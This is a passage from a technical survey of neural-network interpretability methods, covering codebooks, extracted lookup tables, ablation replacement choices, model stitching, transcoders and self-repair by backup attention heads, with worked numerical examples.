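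A more controlled experiment used sequences from a random finite-state machine with 100 states, each of which had ten random successors. The model saw each state as two digits. Without codebooks, 96.8% of the transitions it generated were valid. When codebooks were added throughout the model and each passed on a single code, only 63.7% were valid. Next-token accuracy barely changed, from 46.4% to 45.3%, so it did not reveal most of the damage. When each codebook passed on 128 codes at a time, 95.8% of transitions were valid, but 128 codes are much harder to interpret than one.

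Tamkin and colleagues analysed the single-code version. Many of its codes corresponded to individual states of the machine, with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Replacing the codes for one state with those for another shifted the model's predictions to the successors of the new state. The codes therefore influence the output as expected, at least in a model that had to learn to use them.

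The KO encoder was not trained to produce clusters, so finding them is a discovery about that encoder, whereas a codebook model has clusters because the bottleneck added during training allows nothing else. Tamkin and colleagues also tried fitting codebooks while keeping the original model's parameters fixed, and performance was significantly worse. The original activations evidently did not fall into a few groups that the codes could replace.

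The same distinction came up in early work on recurrent networks. Das and Mozer designed a network that clusters its hidden states while it learns, assuming that the true state is discrete and that inaccurate weights have added noise to it. Kolen pointed out that the states of another design, which has a step function in its feedback loop, cluster in the same way as those of a digital circuit. Building in discrete states is a sensible way to get an interpretable network, but it can't show how an unrestricted network would have solved the problem.

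### Chunks in finished networks

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, looked for recurring patterns in networks without retraining them. They began with small recurrent networks that predict the next letter in sequences containing words such as ABCD. They clustered each neuron's activations separately and wrote the hidden state as a string of cluster numbers. A lookup table from these strings to the current input letter gave the correct letter every time on test data.

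This table recovers the input from the hidden state, which is easier than performing the network's task. Changing the hidden state gives stronger evidence. When Wu and colleagues replaced it with the state that normally follows another letter, the prediction changed accordingly. They also trained two networks on the words ABCD and JKLMN, then switched both to the new word ABCDLMN. In one network, they replaced the state at D with the cluster centre that normally leads to L. That network predicted the new sequences more accurately than the unmodified one.

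LLaMA-3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, too many for this method. Wu and colleagues instead averaged the activations over many occurrences of a word such as "cheese". They kept only the neurons whose values stayed close to the average and called the resulting pattern a chunk. A new activation vector contains the chunk if it is close enough to the average on those neurons alone. Chunks for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" detected their words with few false alarms. Imposing a chunk on the model steered its text towards the topic, and setting the chunk's neurons to zero could make it avoid the word.

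For text without labelled words, Wu and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2,000 vectors for each layer, using sentences from Jane Austen's *Emma*. In the early layers, some vectors recurred with commas or adjectives. They did not report how the model's predictions change if only these vectors may pass through a layer. Given the poor results with codebooks in a fixed model, the predictions would probably get much worse. The chunks they found are evidence that recognisable patterns recur and affect the output, but they do not form a table that can replace a layer.

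### How tables grow

A table for a module with n inputs that can each take k values needs kⁿ rows. The networks in Koul and colleagues' Atari experiments have 32 hidden units, so two bins per unit would give about 4.3 billion possible hidden states. For one layer of LLaMA-3, with two bins per activation, the number of possible states would have more than 1,200 digits.

Clustering whole vectors avoids most of this growth, because the table needs rows only for combinations that occur. A bottleneck of 64 three-valued units has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible settings, but only 1,898 appeared in Breakout. The table stays small only if the same combinations recur, however. When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with randomness, different rounds visited mostly different states, and the machines were no longer easy to analyse.

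Codebooks keep the list of vectors short, but the number of possible combinations is again large. A codebook of 2,000 codes that passes on four at a time has about 665 billion possible outputs. A reader can study the 2,000 codes one by one if each contributes something recognisable regardless of the others.

*The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) tested this in an agent that learns to predict how its environment will change. The agent plays Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and describes each image with a combination of codes from a list of 512. For every code, Eaton and colleagues computed a heatmap of the image regions most relevant to it, cut out those regions, and used a separate image-recognition network to measure how similar the regions were.

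A few codes consistently corresponded to grass, water or stone, but for most codes the image regions were hardly more alike than randomly chosen ones. Eaton and colleagues suggest that training does not encourage the agent to give each object its own code, since it only has to reconstruct the whole image from all the codes together. Their measurement is limited because they had to discard the 90% of heatmaps that were blank, and because the network used to measure similarity was trained on photographs, which look quite unlike Crafter's simple graphics. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a discrete code has a meaning of its own.

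### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

All these tables depend on recorded data, so they may stop matching the original network when the inputs change. Friedman and colleagues found that simplified models can match the original on familiar data but diverge from it on new data. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) mentions similar doubts about methods that train new components to replace parts of a model, such as transcoders.

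Wang and colleagues' experiments show that the table can do better than the network. They trained two small networks, for grammars 3 and 4, that classified all short test strings correctly. The machines extracted from them were wrong and scored only 93% and 98%. On strings of 20 to 200 symbols, the networks made more errors as the strings got longer, while the machines made fewer.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the test favours any machine that rejects most strings. Only about 6 in 100 million binary strings of length 200 satisfy grammar 4. Wang and colleagues kept the natural proportions in their samples of 100,000, so a machine that rejected everything would almost certainly have made no errors at that length. An even mix of valid and invalid strings would test the machine more fairly. Measuring fidelity would also require counting how often the machine and the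 network agree, including on strings that the network gets wrong.

The difference also appeared with fully correct machines. After 40 epochs of training on grammar 3, a network misclassified 1,037 of 100,000 long strings, while its machine classified all of them correctly. The machine is the better classifier, so it fails to predict the network's output on those 1,037 strings.

In the Atari games, a small change to the environment would distinguish explanations that currently look equivalent. If each round of Pong started at a random moment, a list of actions indexed by time and a table mapping images to actions would soon give different moves. Comparing both with the original network would show which describes it better.

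### Whether a large table explains anything

The number of rows is a poor guide to how much a table explains. An exact table for the parity of 20 bits has 1,048,576 rows, but one sentence describes them all. Adler and colleagues give the example of a network that detects whether both inputs are 1 in any of three pairs: 3 and 6, 2 and 4, or 7 and 9. Its table has 1,024 rows for ten input bits, but listing the three pairs gives the whole rule. The researchers find such rules from the weights rather than from recorded activations. Here, inputs 3 and 6 feed the same two neurons, and that shared pattern identifies them as a pair. So far, the method works mainly for Boolean formulas in networks with a single hidden layer.

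Memorised facts are different because they may have no shorter description. Nobody can derive a country's capital from its name, so a complete account of the capitals a model has memorised has to list them. The 1,000 transitions in Tamkin and colleagues' random machine are also arbitrary, so the model must memorise them. Specifying ten random successors for each of 100 states takes about 4,400 bits, and no formula can do it in fewer on average. Here a large table is a complete explanation of what the model has stored.

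Such a table does not explain how the model finds the right entry, but experiments on the codes are more informative. Exchanging the codes in all the feedforward layers, which process each position separately, changed the predicted successors almost completely. Exchanging them in only one feedforward layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. The model therefore seems to hold the current state in several feedforward layers at once.

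## What ablation shows and misses in larger networks

When a researcher removes a learned module from KO(8,2), an ordinary Reed-Muller operation can replace it. Attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer of a language model, have no classical version. The researcher therefore has to choose what replaces a removed head, and this choice can determine which heads look important.

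### What to put in a module's place

Let a(x) be the module's output for the input x. The common replacements are as follows.

| Replacement | Value used instead of a(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | E[a(X)], the average over many inputs |
| Resampling | a(x′), where x′ is a random input |
| Counterfactual | a(π(x)), where π(x) is x with one relevant detail changed |
| Cluster resampling | a(x′), where x′ is a random input with similar activations elsewhere in the network |
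| Optimised constant | the c that minimises E[L(M(X, c), M(X))] |
| Trained substitute | s(h(x)), where h(x) is the module's input and s is a simpler trained function |

For the optimised constant, M(X) is the intact network's output, M(X, c) is its output when c replaces the module, and L measures the difference between them.

In a made-up example, a network outputs A + |B|, where A and B are the outputs of two modules. There are four equally likely inputs. Inputs 1 and 2 resemble each other, and so do inputs 3 and 4.

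| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| B | −2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |

The cost of a replacement is the average squared change in the network's output.

| Replacement | Cost for A | Cost for B | Module that looks more important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 104 | 10 | A |
| Mean | 4 | 5 | B |
| Resampling | 8 | 2 | A |
| Cluster resampling | 0 | 2 | B |
| Optimised constant | 4 | 1 | A |

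Replacing A with zero makes it look vital because A's average is large, although that average carries no information about the input. The mean is a bad replacement for B because it equals 1, a value B never takes, and the best constant is 3. Cluster resampling leaves A unchanged, since similar inputs share the same A. A counterfactual that swaps inputs 1 and 3 and inputs 2 and 4 would change only A, while one that swaps similar inputs would change only B. A trained substitute with access to the input could replace either module without hurting performance, so it measures how easy a module is to imitate, not how much the network needs it.

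The choice of replacement value also matters in real models. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compared replacements in GPT-2-small, an early language model, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". For the median module, the loss with the optimised constant was 11% of the loss with zeros, 18% of that with resampling and 33% of that with the mean.

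They explain the gap by distinguishing deletion, which removes information that the module supplied, from what they call spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing makes later layers process the input as a different one or gives them a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Any replacement that ignores the input is either a constant or a random mixture of constants. A mixture's loss is an average of its constants' losses, so it cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant. Any further loss from substituting a zero or a random sample must therefore come from spoofing. The optimised constant may still cause some spoofing, so the increase in loss it produces is an upper limit on the effect of deletion.

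The choice of replacement can change how good an explanation looks. A circuit is a small part of a model that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task while the researcher ablates everything else. Earlier researchers had found a circuit for the names task by hand. With the older replacements, an automated search found smaller circuits with about 85% less loss than the hand-made one. With optimised constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss, so the hand-made circuit looks much better.

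Training the constants takes extra computation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts each constant at the module's mean and trains it for up to 1,000 steps of 20 examples. For GPT-2-small's 144 heads and 12 feedforward layers, that is up to about three million examples in total. Cluster resampling also reduces unfamiliar combinations, but it requires storing many recorded activations and searching them for each replacement.

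Mean ablation and resampling remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. If every prompt stops just before a name, the replacement activation still carries the information that a name comes next, so a head that supplies only this information will look useless.

A replacement can also do damage because it is a large disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for this with a random perturbation as large as the ablation. Resampling ranked the vision network's 12 blocks almost exactly as the original ablation did, and was significantly more damaging in seven of them. A random sample differs from the current activation by about √2 times as much as the mean does, which is why resampling did twice as much damage to A in the example. The paper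 takes the results as evidence that damage largely reflects how fragile the network is at each position. Without such a control, researchers can easily attribute the effect of a block's location to its content.

### Resetting, freezing and retraining

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer of a trained network to its random initial weights, left the other layers as trained, and measured the error on test images. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, resetting the first layer ruined the classification, but resetting any other layer had little effect. Giving any layer new random weights instead reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

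The initial weights contain nothing learned from the images, so the difference most likely arises because the other layers adapted to those particular values during training. Resetting a layer therefore removes what training changed in it, which may be much less than everything the layer does. In a KO code, what training changed is nearly everything the networks do, because their outputs start close to zero.

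Zhang and colleagues also tested ResNets, image classifiers made of blocks that each add their output to their input. The table below gives error rates in percent. The reset column shows the average after resetting one block. For the last two columns, they froze or removed all blocks except the first in each of the network's four stages, then trained the rest from the start.

| Network and images | Full network | One block reset | Blocks frozen at initial values | Blocks removed |
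|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

(The last column is the same for both networks because they differ only in the blocks that were removed.)

On CIFAR10, which has ten kinds of image, a ResNet152 trained without 46 of its 50 blocks has an error rate only 0.7 percentage points higher than the full network's. The four remaining blocks learned to do the whole task themselves, so this result doesn't show that the other 46 do almost nothing in the full network. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the individually dispensable layers of the full trained ResNet152 together, it performed poorly. Each layer was dispensable only while the others remained, and the same redundancy can make the order of restoration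 matter.

An attention head normally computes from the text how much weight to give each position. *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2020) fixed the patterns of all but one head in each encoder layer before training, using rules based only on position. Translation quality did not suffer, and with little training data it rose by up to 3 points in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. The other parts of the model could adapt to the fixed patterns during training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that translation does not require many learned patterns, but it doesn't show much about what would happen if someone put the fixed patterns into a finished model.

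Leaving the rest of the network unchanged avoids this problem, but the unchanged layers may then receive activations that did not occur in training. Measuring performance before and after retraining separates the two problems reasonably well, though it requires another training run for each module or group of modules. For short codes, such as TurboAE with 40-bit messages, an optimal decoder separates them more cleanly, but no comparable decoder exists for the inner layers of a language model.

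### Joining two networks with a trained connector

A module can also come from another trained network. The two networks usually arrange their activations differently, so the researcher adds a connector, or stitching layer, between them. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method for image classifiers. The stitched network is

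F(x) = T₂(S(R₁(x))),

where R₁ is the beginning of network 1, S is the connector and T₂ is the end of network 2. Only S is trained. It is usually an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a vector, so it should be too simple to solve the task alone.

There are two ways to find S. Direct matching makes S(R₁(x)) as close as possible to network 2's own activations at that point, and it needs only a least-squares calculation. Task-loss matching trains S by gradient descent until the stitched network gives good final answers.

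In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) tried both task-loss matching and direct matching on pairs of networks with the same design but different random starting weights. With task-loss matching, stitched ResNet-20 networks reached nearly the accuracy of network 2 at most layers, and even the worst connection reached 80% of that accuracy. Direct matching often worked as well, but accuracy collapsed at several layers. They concluded that a simple map can generally convert one network's activations into those of another network with the same design.

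Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, showed that a successful trained connector is weak evidence that two layers are similar. They tried every pairing of layers and checked which gave the highest accuracy. A layer's best match should be itself within one network, and the layer in the same position in another network of the same design. The table shows how often this happened.

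| Networks | Task-loss matching | Direct matching | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with itself | 64% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Vision transformer with itself | 24% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Two ResNet-18s | 35% | 66% | 12.5% |
| Two vision transformers | 10% | 12% | 8.3% |

Within a single network, the perfect connector changes nothing. Training began from the direct match, yet gradient descent still found connectors between distant layers that scored as well or better. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to the connectors producing activations unlike any the receiving network normally gets, but which still lead it to the right answer. Direct matching avoids this problem but, as Csiszárik and colleagues had found, it sometimes fails where a trained connector succeeds. For two vision transformers, neither method did much better than guessing.

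Newer work has improved the test but also made its results harder to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) replaces accuracy with fidelity, measured as how often the stitched network agrees with network 2. It also argues that a connection in one direction is not enough evidence that two networks work alike. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) adds that a connector needs to produce only a few activations sufficient for the task, so it may skip most of the variation in the receiving network. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), stitched combinations of large vision models could outperform the models they came from, which means those combinations were not behaving exactly like either source.

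The swaps in TurboAE needed no connector, because all its encoders send symbols over the same channel.

### From transcoders to written explanations

A transcoder is a trained substitute for one feedforward layer of a language model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and TC(x) = W₂z + b₂.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and there are many more features than the layer has inputs. Training minimises

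‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ·Σ|zⱼ|,

where MLP(x) is the original layer's output. The sum penalises active features, so only a few are active for any given token and a reader has fewer to examine. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features from one transcoder and found a recognisable pattern in the texts that activated 41 of them.

To test fidelity, the paper puts the transcoder into the model and measures the loss on 3.2 million tokens, with the intact model as the best case and mean ablation of the layer as the worst. For models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the two cases differ by roughly 0.1 on the paper's plots. Even a useless transcoder could therefore raise the loss by only about 0.1, so the result is informative only because the paper shows both limits.

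Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried to replace part of a model with English sentences. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and allowed 32 of them to be active at a time. One language model wrote a short explanation of each feature from texts that activated it. Another, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, read each explanation and a passage of text and estimated how active the feature should be. These estimates then replaced the transcoder's own feature activations.

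With every feature rewritten, the loss was about the same as with the layer's output set to zero, and matched that of a Pythia model trained on 10 to 15% of the data. Using the transcoder with its true activations had already raised the loss to that of a model trained on 25% of the data.

False alarms were the main problem. If the reader correctly rejected 99% of inactive features, it would still mark about 330 of them as active per token, ten times the number that should be active. It actually rejected about 80%, producing more than 6,500 false alarms per token. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the estimates so that each feature was active as often as in the transcoder, which removed many false alarms but also some correct activations. Without the rescaling, the model performed as if it had barely been trained.

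They conclude that the explanations are not specific enough. However, the result also depends on how well Llama 3 8B uses the explanations, and it is a weak model by current standards. A stronger model might make better use of the same explanations. Testing this would take a lot of compute, since 10,000 prompts required 327 million separate estimates. For now, an explanation that sounds right to a person can still be too vague to replace the feature it describes.

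### The share of loss recovered

Papers often summarise the quality of a substitute by the share of loss recovered,

(L_deleted − L_substitute) / (L_deleted − L_intact).

The score is 1 if the substitute does not increase the loss and 0 if it is no better than deletion. The score depends heavily on what counts as deletion. Suppose an intact model has a loss of 3.0 and a substitute raises it to 3.3.

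| Baseline for deletion | Loss after deletion | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Module replaced by its mean | 3.4 | 25% |
| Module replaced by zero | 4.5 | 80% |
| Whole model guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens | 10.8 | 96% |

The substitute is the same in each row. It lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a quarter, which the 96% figure does not show.

In Li and Janson's results for the median module in GPT-2-small, their optimised constant would recover 89% of the loss against a baseline of zeros, 82% against resampling and 67% against the mean. Because the constant carries no information about the input, a score of 89% against zeros may mean only that a substitute avoids the disruption zeros cause.

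Comparison with a broken encoder would also make almost any code look good. The compressed TinyKO makes 1.8 times as many errors as KO(8,2) at −4 dB, yet it recovers 99.99% of the performance when the baseline is a broken encoder with a BER of 0.5. KO researchers avoid this problem by using a good classical code as the baseline.

The best constant is a stricter baseline for language models, and reporting all three losses lets readers compute any ratio they like. Paulo and Belrose instead convert the loss into an amount of training data, which is much easier to judge. Their method requires saved versions of the model from throughout training, and its result is approximate because Pythia's loss on their prompts did not fall steadily.

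### Later layers that compensate

Even with a well-chosen replacement, ablation can understate a module's role if later modules compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's importance in two ways, both using the predicted token's logit, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to that logit. The total effect is how much ablating the layer changes the logit when all later layers respond to the ablation.

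For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the lost direct effect alone would have done, even though it also deprived later layers of information. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more. Later feedforward layers, which normally reduce the score of the leading token, reduced it less. McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The network had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for spare capacity.

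Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

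Part of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides its final activations by a scale factor S that grows with their size. Removing a head usually makes them smaller, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything that remains counts for more. The change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·(change in direct effect).

With a logit of 10, a lost contribution of 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for 30% of self-repair. The effect also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, S/S′ was above 1 for 91% of tokens when the replacement was a resampled output and for all of them when it was zeros. Power normalisation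 in the KO encoder has a similar effect.

### Searching for backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) gives a clear case of redundant modules from the names task in GPT-2-small. Three heads are known to copy the correct name to the output. The gap between the logits of the two names is originally 2.57, and ablating all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight documented backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

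Gong and colleagues address this by removing the three main heads and then measuring every other head again. A head's score is the size of its ablation effect after this removal minus the size of its effect in the intact model. This score ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the 94% result does not simply reflect damage to the model.

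The method takes about two runs per head, but only if the researcher already knows which heads to remove first. GPT-2-small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, and testing the remaining heads after removing each set would take about 69 million runs over the prompts. Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring each module in the intact model cannot always distinguish a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant module, so there is no general shortcut to this search.

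Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on after damage. They think that compensating modules already oppose the main signal in the intact model, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. To test this, they asked four models whether statements were true or false and varied the strength of the main signal gradually. They paired each statement x with a version x′ that had the opposite truth value. If a(x) and a(x′) are the main neuron's activations, m is their midpoint and Δ = a(x′) − a(x), then setting the neuron to v corresponds to a dose of

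λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The dose λ is 1 for the intact model, 0 for a signal that favours neither answer, and −1 for a complete reversal. With activations of 3 and 1, replacing the activation with the mean, 2, gives a dose of 0, as intended. Replacing it with zero gives −2, which is beyond a complete reversal. If the activations are 2.2 and 1.8, replacing with zero gives −10. Zero ablation can thus push the model strongly towards the wrong answer when the researcher meant only to remove a signal.

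For doses λ within the natural range from −1 to 1, the contribution of a later neuron or other small unit was close to a straight line, own + γλ. Of 81 units tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these worked against the main signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two other doses fairly well. A backup that switches on only at a certain level of damage would instead produce a flat line followed by a jump.

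The two accounts can describe the same head. A head with own = 0.4 and γ = −0.4 contributes nothing in the intact model, 0.4 when the signal is absent and 0.8 when it is reversed. Gong and colleagues' method would identify it as a dormant backup, although its contribution follows the same straight line in all three cases. On the names task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed such lines. Their evidence for gradual release is good, but it comes mainly from one kind of question with a one-word answer. The remedy also requires a matched opposite for every input.

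### Less repair in larger models

Most detailed studies of compensation use small models, and recent evidence suggests that their results do not carry over to large ones. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads that retrieve the correct name in six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. They compared the models at the point where ablation had removed 0.5 logits of the heads' direct contribution in each.

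| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss left in the final output | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| Suppression of the correct name in the intact model | 1.1 | 0.2 |

In the small model the output improved slightly, so someone looking only at the output would conclude that the retrieval heads didn't help. In the large model, three quarters of the damage remained.

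The last row explains much of the difference. Some heads lower the score of whatever name the model is about to predict. When the retrieval heads send a weaker signal, these heads subtract less, which offsets part of the damage. In the 12-billion-parameter model, these heads subtract little to begin with, so they can offset little of the damage, and the other attention heads also compensate less. This agrees with Ahmad and colleagues' view that compensation depends on opposition already present in the intact model.

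Gupta and colleagues split the repair that follows an ablation into three parts: reduced suppression, changes in all other modules, and the final rescaling. With ten retrieval heads removed from GPT-2 XL, these parts contributed 0.32, 0.51 and about 0.14 logits, respectively. This breakdown shows whether an ablation did little damage because the module mattered little or because other modules compensated. It works only when the researcher knows which output is correct and can add up the modules' direct contributions to it. It also misses any effect a module has by passing information to later modules.

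The trend also matters for compression. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M with only 4 bits each, using a deliberately crude method, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits but the output fell by only 0.54. Compression that looks harmless in a small model can therefore do much more damage in a large one. They found the same trend in a second model family, OPT, but only for retrieving names.
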